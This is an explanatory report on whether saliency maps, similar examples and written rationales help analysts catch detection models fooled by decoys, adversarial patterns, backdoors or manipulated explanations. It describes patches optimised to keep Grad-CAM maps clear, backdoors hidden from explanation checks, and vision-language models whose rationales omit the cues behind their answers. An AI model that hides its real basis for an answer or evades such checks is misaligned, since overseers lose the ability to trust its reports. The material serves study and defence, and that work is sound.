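Opacity causes most of its harm after an error is discovered. If troops find a launcher on a hill where the model reported nothing, an analyst using the published rule can see within minutes that netting hid two wheels, and can then look for other places where the same netting might have worked. With an opaque model, the cause could be the netting, an adversarial pattern, a planted trigger, haze, or an ordinary mistake that doesn't involve the enemy. These causes need different remedies: new camouflage requires retraining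 the model, a planted trigger may require scrapping it, and haze requires only another picture. Engineers can narrow down the causes by covering parts of the image and running the model again, but an analyst who has only a box and a score cannot.

Even specialists with the right tools may be unable to tell what triggers a backdoor. In a 2024 competition, researchers tried to recover the triggers for 16 backdoors in a network and make them recognisable to people. The competitors knew 12 of the backdoors in advance but not the other four. One hundred participants looked at the results and picked what each trigger showed from eight options. With the second-placed tool, built by one of the TrojAI teams, 92 percent recognised a clownfish but only 3 percent recognised an apple, compared with about 12 percent expected from guessing. Reese and colleagues note that a model is harder to debug and repair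 when people cannot interpret its triggers.

An agency that cannot establish the cause also cannot tell how far the problem extends. If a cross on the roof made the model miss the launcher on the hill, every earlier report of "no launcher" for ground with such a cross is suspect, and the rest may be sound. An agency that doesn't know the cause must either recheck the whole archive by other means or trust it all as before.

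## What an explanation shows when a detection has been manipulated

An explanation gives the analyst something to examine besides a box and a score. But it usually comes from the same image and model as the alert, so even an accurate explanation describes the model and adds no new evidence about what is on the ground. It can still expose a deception if the model responded to something unrelated to a real target.

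### How software makes a saliency map

Grad-CAM is one of the best-known ways to make a saliency map. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) designed it for convolutional networks, which pass an image through a series of layers. Each layer has many channels, each responding to a visual feature such as long tubes or foliage. A channel outputs a small grid of numbers showing how strongly it responded in each part of the image.

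The software runs the image through the network and notes the raw score *y* for one class, such as "launcher". It then goes back to the last convolutional layer and calculates how much *y* would rise if each number in each grid rose slightly. Averaging these slopes over a grid gives channel *k* its weight:

αₖ = (1/*Z*) × sum over all cells (*i*, *j*) of ∂*y*/∂*A*ₖ(*i*, *j*)

where *A*ₖ(*i*, *j*) is the channel's response in cell (*i*, *j*) and *Z* is the number of cells. Finally, the software adds up the weighted responses in each cell and replaces negative totals with zero:

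map(*i*, *j*) = max(0, α₁*A*₁(*i*, *j*) + α₂*A*₂(*i*, *j*) + … + αₙ*A*ₙ(*i*, *j*))

The analyst sees these numbers as colours stretched over the image.

Suppose there are only two channels, one for tubes with a weight of 0.6 and one for foliage with a weight of −0.4. In a cell over the vehicle, the responses are 5 and 1, and the map shows 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 1, or 2.6. In a cell over some trees, the responses are 0 and 4, which gives −1.6, and the map shows this as zero. The trees counted against a launcher, but on the map they look the same as ground that made no difference. Setting negative values to zero therefore removes the evidence against a launcher, which an analyst who suspects a dummy would particularly want to see.

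The map is also coarse. In two of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, its grid has 14 by 14 cells. Over one of the 227-metre squares from the Chinese coast search, each cell would be about 16 metres across, which is more than the length of a 12-metre launcher. Such a map could show that the network responded to the vehicle, but not which part it responded to. Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge that a heat map over a cat doesn't make clear why the network chose "tiger cat". They combined Grad-CAM with a sharper method that brings out details such as the stripes.

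Even a sharp map shows only where the network responded, not how it used that part of the image. Cynthia Rudin makes this objection in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) and warns that maps can create false confidence, especially when people see only the map for the correct class. The maps for "launcher" and "lorry" might both mark the same vehicle, and an analyst who saw only the "launcher" map would take it as evidence of a launcher.

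Grad-CAM needs access to the network's internal values, which a vendor may keep secret. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) offers a method that doesn't need them. An older method, which doesn't need them either, covers one part of the image at a time and records how far the score falls. Like Grad-CAM, both methods show only which regions of the image mattered.

### Similar examples

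Software finds similar examples by comparing the network's internal measurements of the new image with those of past images. *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples* (Vadillo, Santana and Lozano, 2021) also describes networks that classify an image by comparing it with prototypes, which are typical examples of each class. The comparison produces the verdict, so it is not an explanation added afterwards. But the paper cites attacks that changed these networks' explanations without changing their verdicts.

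The software can return only what the archive holds. If every launcher-shaped object in the archive is a real launcher, an inflatable dummy will appear beside five real launchers, which makes it look more convincing. The matches might even be older dummies that analysts labelled as launchers.

### Written rationales

Of the different kinds of explanation, a written rationale is the most like a colleague's answer. A vision-language model generates it the same way it generates any other text, so it may not describe what determined the verdict. Researchers test this by changing something that affects the verdict and checking whether the rationale mentions it.

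In *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) asked a dozen models which of two objects in a photograph was closer to the camera. They nudged the models towards one answer, either in the text (with a hint, for example) or in the image (by thickening the outline around one object). Most of the models almost never mentioned the nudge. Those trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering mentioned it much more often, but less often when it was in the image than in the text. Sometimes a model reasoned correctly towards the right answer and then abruptly gave the wrong one, which Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest using as a warning sign.

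*Beyond What They Say* (Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues, November 2026) reports a test in which the model Qwen2.5-VL-7B had to name the colour of a polygon. The researchers used 50 scenes that the model got right without help, and added marks to the image that endorsed a wrong answer. The model chose that answer in 44 scenes, and in 40 of them its explanation did not mention the marks. When the researchers also added a written hint for the same wrong answer, the model chose it in 49 scenes, but only 6 of the explanations mentioned neither cue. The explanations therefore mentioned a cue more often, even though the model gave more wrong answers. Most were still incomplete, since 35 of the 49 mentioned only the hint and 8 mentioned the marks.

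Asking the model to give its visual evidence and acknowledge any cues did not help much either. On 40 matched scenes, this prompt cut unacknowledged errors from 6 to 0, but the model still chose the wrong answer 39 times. Models differed widely in how easily they were misled. Qwen3.5-9B followed the marks in 8 of 48 scenes when they appeared alone and in 24 when the hint was added, while InternVL3.5-8B followed them in 31 of 33 scenes when they appeared alone and in all 33 with the hint.

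These results are discouraging for imagery analysis because rationales are more likely to omit cues in the image than hints typed into the software. An opponent can put cues in the image, for example by painting a roof, but usually cannot type hints into the analyst's software.

Removing objects gives a similar result. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) describes tests of eight models on thousands of pairs of images that differ by one object. The researchers measured how far removing the object shifted the model's answer probabilities, and whether the explanations mentioned the object. The correlation between the two averaged 0.30 when models answered before explaining, and 0.20 when they reasoned first. On a second set of images, the averages were 0.26 and 0.13. Measurement errors probably lowered these figures somewhat, since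 a manual check found faults in about 12 percent of the edits or their descriptions. But the correlation is weak, so a feature's mention in an explanation is weak evidence of how much it affected the answer.

Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025), in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, tested models' explanations by changing the parts of the image that the explanations cited. If a model gave a man's stethoscope as its reason for answering "doctor", they could replace the stethoscope with headphones and check whether the answer and the explanation changed to match. Five models scored between 0.44 and 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1. The scores depend partly on which AI model does the judging, and the best model's score fell from 0.67 to 0.56 when a different judge was used.

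There is also evidence in favour of written rationales. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's explanation helps an observer predict its answer to a similar question. Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an observer is right 80 percent of the time without the explanation and 85 percent with it, the explanation removes 5 of the 20 percentage points of error, a gain of 25 percent. Across 18 models, the gain ranged from 11 to 37 percent. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations written by other models, even stronger ones. However, 5 to 15 percent of the explanations led all five observers, which were AI models, to the wrong prediction.

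Mayne and colleagues used written descriptions of patients, employees and the like, while the tests on images mostly used small open models. Stronger models may explain their reading of an image better. On present evidence, a written rationale is a useful clue to how a model behaves, but it may leave out something in the image that affected the verdict.

### A hidden launcher

Experiments on explanations and deception mostly use edited everyday photographs. For launchers and dummies, one can only reason from how the methods work.

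If the model misses a launcher, it raises no alert, so the analyst has no explanation to read. Software can still compute a map for that square that scores each pixel for the class "launcher". *We Can Always Catch You* (2021) reports doing this for images in which an adversarial pattern had hidden people from a detector. The researchers expected the pattern to score low on the map for "person", but its pixels often scored much higher than the rest of the image.

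Grad-CAM needs only one forward pass through the network and part of a backward pass, so an agency could run it on every square and look for hot spots where the model reported no detection. It would then serve as an alarm for adversarial patterns rather than an explanation. It would raise false alarms because real objects also produce hot spots, a weakness of defences based on saliency maps that the survey *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022) points out. It would probably not help against a tunnel or a false barn roof, which leave no pattern for the map to mark.

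### A false detection caused by a pattern

A map is most useful when a pattern has made the model report something that is not there. In *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*, Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash (2018) pasted patterns into the corners of 50,000 photographs, covering about 8 percent of each. The patterns made a classifier give a wrong answer the researchers had chosen 99.98 percent of the time, such as labelling a French bulldog a soccer ball. But on average, 76 percent of the heat on the Grad-CAM map for the wrong answer fell on the pattern. An analyst who received a launcher alert for a farm and saw most of the heat on a square of coloured noise on the barn roof would have good reason to reject the alert.

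Subramanya and colleagues then designed patterns to avoid this. Their software looked for the pattern with the lowest value of

error in producing the chosen wrong answer + *λ* × heat on the pattern

where *λ* sets how much weight to put on keeping the map clear. The new patterns drew only 7 percent of the heat, slightly less than they would have drawn if the heat had been spread evenly. They also misled maps made by covering parts of the image, although the researchers had designed them only against Grad-CAM.

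This weakened the attack, and the model now gave the chosen wrong answer only 78 percent of the time. *SentiNet* (2018), which proposes using Grad-CAM to locate such patterns, also suggests that an attacker cannot minimise the heat without weakening the attack. Subramanya and colleagues tested only patterns pasted in by software. The attack would probably weaken more with a painted pattern, which would have to fool the model and keep the map clear from many angles and in different kinds of light.

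### A good decoy

A saliency map would probably mark the turret and barrel of an inflatable tank, as it would on a real one. The map would accurately show which parts of the image the model relied on, and it would reassure the analyst even though the detection was false.

If the dummy and a real tank produce the same image, any explanation computed from that image and the model will be the same for both. By Bayes' rule, the explanation multiplies the odds of a real tank by

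P(explanation | real tank) / P(explanation | dummy) = 1

If the model has flagged 20 real tanks and 40 perfect dummies, each has a one in three chance of being real, and looking at the heat map doesn't change that. An analyst who treats the highlighted turret as independent confirmation, and triples the odds, will wrongly put the chance at 60 percent. This counts the same evidence twice, because the alert and the heat map both come from the same pixels.

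*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) makes a more general version of this argument. It compares two cases in which a model's predictions are perfect and the explanation describes the model perfectly, but the model works the same way as the phenomenon in only one of them. A scientist who relies on the explanation has equally good support in both cases but is wrong in one. The reasoning also applies to decoys, because how well an explanation fits a model doesn't show whether the model is right about the world.

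With a crude dummy, the heat map might highlight a guy rope or only one end of the vehicle, which might prompt the analyst to look again. An explanation therefore helps most with decoys that a careful person could probably have spotted without it.

### A backdoor

Researchers can test saliency maps directly with backdoors, because whoever plants a backdoor knows exactly which pixels caused the wrong answer. In *What Do You See?*, Lin, Lee and Celik (2020) planted backdoors in 36 image classifiers and tested seven ways of making a map. In one example, a yellow square in the corner made the classifier call any picture a tench, a freshwater fish. When the picture showed a harvester, the map marked the hay instead of the square.

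Lin and colleagues scored each method by replacing the region it marked with the original pixels and checking whether the network then gave the right answer. Grad-CAM did well on ResNet-50 networks, where it usually marked the whole trigger. On the other two types of network, it marked only a small part of the trigger, and replacing that part often did not correct the answer. LIME, one of the methods in the hotel-review experiment, did best. In 16 of the 18 networks with small triggers of varied colours, textures and shapes, it restored the right answer at least 96 percent of the time. With the largest triggers, its success rate mostly fell below 70 percent.

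Other results are partly encouraging. *Explainability Matters* (2021) reports that the heat on medical images shifted towards the trigger after researchers added it. The researchers could compare each image with a clean copy, but an analyst usually has only the version with the trigger. *Rethinking interpretation* (2023) argues that maps of single images cannot find a backdoor, because nobody knows which images contain the trigger. Its method computes one map for a whole class, without using any particular image. These maps showed a recognisable outline of the trigger, but the paper did not test the method on invisible triggers.

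All these researchers knew that something was wrong and where to look. If an orange square makes the model report a launcher as a lorry, the agency may receive no alert. An explanation map for "lorry" might well mark the square, but nobody would have a reason to open the map.

### Changing the map itself

An attacker can also change the explanation without changing the verdict. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, 2019) shows that barely visible changes to a photograph can make its saliency map match any picture the attacker chooses. In one case, the map displayed a message that the explanation was manipulated.

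If *g*(*x*) is the network's output for image *x* and *h*(*x*) is its map, their software looked for an altered image *x*′ with a low value of

‖*h*(*x*′) − target map‖² + *γ*‖*g*(*x*′) − *g*(*x*)‖²

The first part is small when the new map is close to the target, and the second is small when the output has hardly changed. The number *γ* sets the balance between them. Dombrowski and colleagues tried this on 100 images for each of six methods. The maps closely resembled their targets, and none of the classifications changed.

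They explain the weakness geometrically. All the images that get the same score form a surface, and the simplest kind of saliency map shows the direction at right angles to it. In a network of ReLU units, the surface is full of sharp kinks, so a short step along it can change that direction a lot without changing the score.

Dombrowski and colleagues therefore defended the map by computing it with each ReLU replaced by a smooth curve, (1/*β*) ln(1 + e^*βx*), where a smaller *β* gives a gentler bend. They proved that the largest possible change in a gradient map shrinks in proportion to *β*. In their tests, smoothing restored the original maps for all six methods. It changes only the explanations, not the detections. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can attack the smoothed map too, but with much less success.

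Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, changed the network instead. They trained it on images altered to mislead it and added a layer that blurs its internal measurements. The saliency maps then changed less when random noise was added to the image, but random noise is easier to withstand than changes chosen by an attacker. Accuracy on ordinary images also fell, from 96 to 67 percent on one set of photographs and from 91 to 81 percent on another. An agency would be unlikely to accept so many more errors in exchange for better explanations.

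Attackers who can alter the model have more options. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) argues from theory that someone who trains a model can manipulate its explanations at will. *Backdoor Attacks on the DNN Interpretation System* (2020) describes a backdoor that targets the saliency map. The map is correct on clean images, so ordinary checks would miss the backdoor, and none of the common backdoor defences the researchers tried worked.

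*Overcoming Adversarial Attacks for Human-in-the-Loop Applications* (McCoppin, Kennedy and colleagues, 2023), a paper funded by the Air Force Research Laboratory, applies this problem to image analysts. People generally cannot see adversarial changes and so depend on maps to reveal them, but an attacker can distort the maps as well. McCoppin and colleagues suggest comparing the map with a model's prediction of where people would look in the same image, since a disagreement might reveal manipulation, but they concede that attackers can fool models of human attention too. The paper sets out questions and a prototype tool but reports no results.

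The concern is justified for image files that an opponent can edit, but less so for a picture that comes straight from an agency's own satellite. Dombrowski and colleagues made faint changes to pixels, which paint on a vehicle could hardly reproduce. An opponent who can edit the file could also erase the launcher from the image, so altering the explanation map makes more sense when the opponent wants an analyst to accept a false alert that an unaltered map would have exposed.

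An opponent can also exploit a mistake the analyst has already made. Vadillo and colleagues describe an attack for cases where the expert is wrong and the model is right. The attacker changes the model's output to match the expert's error, so that the error seems to be confirmed. This attack applies Magruder's principle to a machine, and an explanation in the expert's own terms would make the false confirmation more convincing.

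### Explanations that would bear on deception

An analyst who suspects a decoy needs to know why the object is more likely to be a launcher than a dummy. The usual explanation shows only why the model scored it as a launcher. Grad-CAM could be adapted to make the comparison, because Selvaraju and colleagues note that it also works for outputs other than class scores. If engineers trained the model to recognise dummies as a separate class, the software could compute the map for the launcher score minus the dummy score. Features that both have, such as tubes and wheels, would largely cancel out, and the map would highlight whatever favours a real launcher. The engineers would need pictures of decoys, and the map would still highlight nothing if a decoy looked exactly like a launcher.

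Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2020), in *Unifying Model Explainability and Robustness via Machine-Checkable Concepts*, tested an automatic check of whether a verdict fits the other evidence in the image. Their software learns features that only some classes share, such as stripes, then checks whether the network's internal measurements contain the features of the predicted class. On one set of small photographs, the check caught at least 98 percent of the images altered by three attack methods, but only 41 percent of those altered by a fourth. On a set with 100 classes, it caught about half of the altered images. It also rejected between 9 and 30 percent of unaltered images, depending on the set. To fool both the classifier and the check, attackers had to make changes more than ten times as large, which were plainly visible.

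This check is suited to catching adversarial patterns, which change the model's output without adding the features that should go with it. It would miss a good decoy, which has those features.

An explanation can expose a decoy only if it uses something the decoy's maker failed to copy. It could show the object beside known dummies as well as real launchers and list the differences, or add a radar image or last week's photograph of the same spot. Suppose that 90 percent of real launchers stand beside fresh vehicle tracks, but only 30 percent of known dummies do. If the odds that the object is a real launcher are 1 to 2, fresh tracks raise them to 3 to 2, a probability of 60 percent, and this time the analyst is right to triple the odds. The tracks would no longer help to tell launchers from dummies once the opponent started driving a lorry past its dummies.

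## Whether explanations help people catch manipulated detections

An explanation can expose a manipulated detection only if the person reading it draws the right conclusion. No published experiment appears to have tested this with trained imagery analysts and alerts manipulated by an opponent. In the closest experiments, the participants were mostly members of the public recruited online, who checked a model's answers about animals, household objects or pieces of text. These experiments at least show what people do with an explanation when the model is wrong.

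### Predicting a fooled model's answer

In *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images*, Folke, Li and colleagues (2021) tested whether explanations help people predict a classifier's mistakes. Natural adversarial images are unaltered photographs that people identify easily but a classifier misclassifies with high confidence. In one, the classifier labelled an accordion as a breastplate.

The 160 participants saw photographs, each with two possible labels, and had to pick the label the classifier had given. When the classifier was wrong, the choice was between the true label and the classifier's wrong one, so participants had to pick the wrong label to answer correctly. One group of forty saw only the photographs. The other three groups of forty also saw saliency maps, similar examples of each label, or both maps and examples.

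Folke and colleagues report their results as the coefficients of a logistic regression. The coefficients that apply to a given case add up to a number *x*, which converts to a probability:

probability of a correct prediction = 1 / (1 + e^−*x*)

For a misleading photograph without an explanation, *x* is −1.06 and the probability is 26 percent. A saliency map raises *x* by 1.01 to −0.05 and the probability to 49 percent. When the classifier was right, the same conversion gives 97 percent without a map and 95 percent with one. These figures describe a typical participant and label, so they may differ a little from the raw averages.

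On misleading photographs, people without a map did much worse than the 50 percent expected by chance, because they assumed that the classifier would identify what they saw. Maps weakened that assumption but raised accuracy only to chance. Showing people similar examples helped less, raising correct predictions on these photographs to 35 percent, and did more harm when the classifier was right, lowering correct predictions from 97 to 88 percent. People who had both kinds of explanation did no better than those who had only maps.

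The value of this improvement depends on how common manipulation is. Suppose analysts performed like these participants on 1,000 alerts, ten of them manipulated. With maps, they would catch about two more manipulated alerts but also doubt about 20 more genuine ones. If 100 of the alerts were manipulated, they would catch 23 more manipulated alerts and doubt 18 more genuine ones.

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, ran a follow-up with the same kind of task, showing maps to 46 people and no maps to 41. The maps raised the share of correct predictions by 14 percentage points when the classifier was wrong and lowered it by about 3 points when the classifier was right. The effect varied a lot between photographs, and people did worse with the map on 33 of the 89.

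Their theory is that people compare the map with the one they would have drawn themselves to justify each label:

P(label, given the map) ∝ P(label) × e^(*λ* × similarity)

Here P(label) is the person's estimate, before seeing the map, of the chance that the classifier chose that label. Similarity runs from 0 to 1, and *λ* sets how strongly it counts. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the model labelled a picture "launcher" and an 80 percent chance that it chose "barn". The map's similarity to the one the analyst would have drawn is 0.8 for a launcher and 0.3 for a barn. If *λ* is 4, the map multiplies the odds of "launcher" by e², or 7.4, and the chance rises to 65 percent. To test the theory, Yang and colleagues had other people circle the regions they thought important for each label. Across the photographs, the theory's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.86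 with people's actual answers.

On a good decoy, the map would look much like the analyst's own map. According to the theory, the analyst would then be more confident that the model had labeled the object a launcher, which is a different question from whether it is one.

### Judging the model and judging the image

Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviews 68 user studies of saliency maps and similarly separates tasks about the AI, such as predicting its answer or finding a bias in it, from tasks about the image, such as naming the bird in it. In tasks about the AI, the maps mostly helped when the AI was wrong, but in tasks about the image, they helped only when the AI was right.

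The overall results are mixed. Of the 47 studies that compared maps with no maps, 55 percent found a benefit, 30 percent found harm and 70 percent found no effect. The percentages total more than 100 because one study could find a benefit in one condition and none in another. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 97 papers on many kinds of explanation and also found mixed effects, both on people's trust and on their understanding of the model.

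An analyst has to decide whether there is a launcher on the ground shown in the image, and judges the model only to help make that decision.

Engineers who investigate a series of odd alerts are examining the AI itself. Müller found that maps helped most consistently in this kind of work, where people look for bugs and biases. But they can also mislead professionals. In one study Müller reviewed, AI developers who had found an apparent problem in a few examples tended to stop looking for others.

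Most of these studies used classifiers, which give one label to a whole picture. A detection model also draws a box, which already shows where it found something. *Do Saliency-Based Explainable AI Methods Help Us Understand AI's Decisions?* compared the detector's output with saliency maps for object detection. Seeing the output alone improved people's understanding of the detector, particularly of its false alarms, and saliency maps added no further benefit.

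### Does the label fit the picture?

In two experiments, people judged whether a classifier's label fitted a picture, which is closer to an analyst's question. Müller counts one as a task about the AI and the other as a task about the image, so the distinction between the two kinds of task is not sharp.

The first study, *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (Stock and Cisse, 2017), made small changes to photographs so that a classifier misread them. It showed each photograph and its new label to five people and counted the label as accepted if at least four said it was relevant. People accepted 22 percent of the labels when they saw the whole photograph and 31 percent when they saw the explanation.

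However, the people who saw the explanation saw only the eight segments of the picture that LIME, the method from the hotel-review experiment, had picked out as most important to the classifier. The increase may therefore come from hiding the rest of the picture, and the experiment does not show what happens when people get both the explanation and the whole picture.

Stock and Cisse regard the increase as a benefit, because the explanation makes the classifier's mistake look more reasonable. They have a point in some cases, such as when an explanation drew attention to a tripod that was in the picture. In others, the fragments were ambiguous enough to make a wrong label, such as "torch" or "honeycomb", seem plausible. Such ambiguity would hinder someone trying to catch a fooled model. A list of alerts that shows only a tight crop around each detection might do the same, because it cuts out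 the surrounding ground and any tracks on it.

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) tested explanations shown alongside the whole picture. Each of the 320 participants, none of them specialists, judged whether the classifier had labelled 30 pictures correctly. Everyone saw the label and the confidence score. Some also saw a saliency map, and others saw the three most similar training pictures with the same label. About a third of the pictures contained faint computed changes that had fooled the classifier.

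On altered pictures of everyday objects, people who saw similar examples were right 75 percent of the time, about 4 percentage points more than people who saw only the score. People who saw saliency maps did as well as those who saw only the score, or slightly better. But when people had to tell dog breeds apart, explanations tended to make them accept the fooled classifier's answer, and they did best with only the score. The maps usually marked a large part of the dog's body rather than a feature that distinguished the breed, and the similar examples often showed a nearly identical breed.

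Telling a launcher from a barn is like the first task, and telling it from a good dummy is more like the second. Trained analysts should do better at spotting dummies than most people do with dogs, because they know the equipment. The researchers also tested 11 experts, but their expertise was in machine learning, and they judged everyday objects. The six who used similar examples were right 77 percent of the time, and the five who used Grad-CAM maps were right 68 percent of the time. None of them worked without an explanation, so the test cannot show whether explanations helped.

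### More agreement or better judgement

The experiment with the most realistic setting comes from *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026). Its 57 participants, who had some background in AI, all checked the same 20 alerts from a model that detects attacks on drone networks. The model was wrong about six of them. One group saw only the model's verdict. A second group had a dashboard of explanations, and a third could ask a chatbot that drew on the same explanations.

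Explanations raised accuracy from 62 percent to 74 percent with the dashboard and 71 percent with the chatbot, but someone who accepted all 20 of the model's verdicts without reading anything would have scored 70 percent. Agreement with the model rose from 74 percent to 86 percent with the dashboard and 89 percent with the chatbot. When people had first judged correctly and the model then wrongly contradicted them, those without explanations kept to their own judgement 57 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent of the time for those with the dashboard and 11 percent for those with the chatbot.

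These averages also show how many of the model's errors people caught, assuming that every decision was a simple yes or no. If *a* is the share of right verdicts that people accepted and *c* is the share of wrong ones that they rejected, then

accuracy = 0.7*a* + 0.3*c*

agreement = 0.7*a* + 0.3(1 − *c*)

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the share of errors people caught, *c* = 0.5 + (accuracy − agreement)/0.6. People caught 30 percent of the errors without explanations, 30 percent with the dashboard and 20 percent with the chatbot. Accuracy rose only because people accepted more of the right verdicts. These are rough estimates because each group had only 19 people.

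The table compares these results with those of the earlier experiments. The figures for everyday objects and dogs are for unaltered pictures, so any mistakes the classifier made on them were not caused by manipulation.

| Task | What people saw | Model's errors caught | Right answers doubted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the label, misleading photographs | Photograph only | 26% | 3% |
| | With saliency map | 49% | 5% |
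| | With similar examples | 35% | 12% |
| Check the label, everyday objects | Confidence score only | 61% | 14% |
| | With Grad-CAM map | 59% | 11% |
| | With similar examples | 63% | 11% |
| Check the label, dog breeds | Confidence score only | 42% | 25% |
| | With Grad-CAM map | 39% | 22% |
| | With similar examples | 33% | 20% |
| Check the alert, drone networks | Verdict only | 30% | 24% |
| | With dashboard | 30% | 7% |
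| | With chatbot | 20% | 7% |

Explanations made people more suspicious of the model when they had to predict a hidden label. When they could see the label and had to accept or reject it, explanations mostly made them more accepting, and only the similar examples of everyday objects helped them catch more errors. The second result is the better guide for analysts, because they always see the alert.

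Accepting more alerts is a good policy while most alerts are right, but an opponent can make most of them wrong. In the earlier example of 1,000 sites, camouflage and decoys reduced the share of alerts that were real to 22 percent. If people kept accepting and rejecting alerts as they did in the drone experiment, they would be right 40 percent of the time without explanations, 44 percent with the dashboard and 36 percent with the chatbot. In practice, they would probably become more suspicious once they noticed how many alerts were wrong.

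*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) provides a clear counterexample. It reanalyses an earlier experiment in which people tried to spot deceptive text with an AI's help, and finds that all three kinds of explanation reliably improved their decisions. People are poor at this task alone, as in the hotel-review experiment, so an explanation that points out suspicious words can tell them something new. The paper recommends first testing people without explanations, then choosing explanations that supply the information they lack, which a saliency map of a good decoy does not do.

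### Persuasive explanations of wrong answers

Written rationales may be harder to resist than maps. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, gave 205 people 40 questions each on subjects such as medicine, law and mathematics. Each question came with an AI's answer and a short explanation written by a language model. Ten of the answers were right and 30 were wrong. People rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and said what the rating was based on.

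In about 65 percent of cases, people said they relied on the explanation. In these cases, trust averaged 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When people relied on their own knowledge, trust averaged 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones. On easy questions, people trusted wrong answers much less than right ones (3.69 against 4.98), but on hard questions they trusted wrong answers slightly more.

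The near-equal averages somewhat overstate the effect. People gave their reason along with their rating, so those convinced by a wrong explanation would naturally cite the explanation, while those who recognized it was wrong might cite their own knowledge. Across all the ratings, people trusted right answers about 0.4 points more than wrong ones. The experiment also had no group without explanations, so it cannot show that the explanations increased trust in wrong answers. It measured how much trust people reported, not how they would have acted.

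Fan and colleagues consider an attacker who controls the explanation, for example by hijacking the software that passes it to the user. A foreign army that puts out a dummy launcher normally controls only what the sensor picks up, but part of the result may still apply. The language model in the experiment was justifying an answer it had been given, and a vision-language model that mistakes a dummy for a launcher might justify its answer just as fluently without any tampering. Its justification might also be less convincing than those in the experiment, because Fan and colleagues had removed the explanations that seemed least trustworthy.

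Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, gave the attacker even more help. They collected decisions from 272 people who had seen various explanations, and trained a model to predict how people respond to them. They used it to adjust the explanations to push other people towards chosen decisions, without changing the AI's recommendations. The tasks included estimating a person's income and spotting toxic text. The altered explanations influenced decisions, and people generally noticed nothing odd about them. An intruder in an agency's network could try this against analysts, but an opponent limited to physical decoys and camouflage could not.

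### An experiment with analysts and decoys

A few studies come closer to imagery analysis, but none involves deception. Morrison, Shin and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Impact of Human Explanation Strategies on Human-AI Visual Decision-Making*, used satellite images of buildings damaged in natural disasters. They asked one group of people to explain their assessments, then showed the explanations to another group as if an AI had written them. Explanations that gave causes improved accuracy and helped people rely less on the AI when it was wrong. But people wrote these explanations after looking at the images, and a model's rationale might not contain the same observations.

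Only about 9 percent of the studies in Müller's review tested experts in the subject of the images, and maps usually did not make these experts more accurate. In one study, maps did not improve experts' accuracy at finding mines in sonar images, which is probably the task closest to reading radar images. In another, maps led medical experts to see disease in normal images.

A direct test would give trained imagery analysts a mix of genuine alerts and ones caused by dummies and adversarial patterns, in both photographs and radar images. Researchers would place the objects themselves, so they would know which alerts were genuine. They would randomly assign the analysts to five groups. The first would see only the box and the score, and the second would also see a saliency map. The third would see a map that marked the most conspicuous object in the image and had nothing to do with the detection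 model. In the dog-breed experiment, people who saw such a map caught 46 percent of the classifier's errors on unaltered pictures, more than those who saw a real one, so a map could help analysts for reasons other than what it reveals about the model. The fourth group would see similar examples that included known dummies, and the fifth would see a second image of the same spot from another sensor.

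The researchers would have to count both the manipulated alerts that analysts caught and the genuine ones they rejected. Otherwise an explanation that only made analysts more suspicious would look like a success, even though, by Heuer's paradox, that suspicion could lead them to reject true evidence. Some analysts should also search whole scenes in which the model had missed a camouflaged launcher. People in the experiments described here always had an answer to predict or check, so the results do not show whether explanations on other alerts make people search more or less carefully for a target the model missed.

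Such an experiment would be large but possible. Suppose explanations raise the share of manipulated alerts that analysts catch from 30 to 45 percent. Researchers would need about 160 independent judgements of manipulated alerts in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. If each analyst judged ten manipulated alerts, and one analyst's judgements had a correlation of 0.1 with each other, each group would need about 300 judgements, or 30 analysts, which makes 150 analysts in all. Keeping manipulation rare, at one alert in 20, would require each analyst to check 200 alerts, which would take about 17 hours at five minutes per alert.

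## Guarding against deception when the model cannot be questioned

Analysts look for deception and limit its effect with methods they call counterdeception. They developed these methods for spies, intercepted messages and photographs, but most of the methods also work on an alert from an opaque model, because they examine the opponent and the scene instead of the model. Engineers can add other measures, such as paying people to try to fool the model before an enemy does.

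### Motive, means and record

The Mind Collection's *Deception Detection* describes a checklist devised by Randy Pherson, a former US intelligence analyst. The checklist covers the opponent's motive, opportunity, means and past practices, how easily the opponent could manipulate the source, and the quality of the evidence. If a model reported a launcher beside a border road, the analyst would ask what the opponent would gain from the agency believing the report, whether the opponent knew when the satellite would pass, and whether it owns dummy launchers and has used them before.

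None of those answers depends on how the model works. The model's opacity matters mainly for the question about the source, because the analyst has to judge how much the opponent has learned about the model and whether the opponent could have gained access to the training data.

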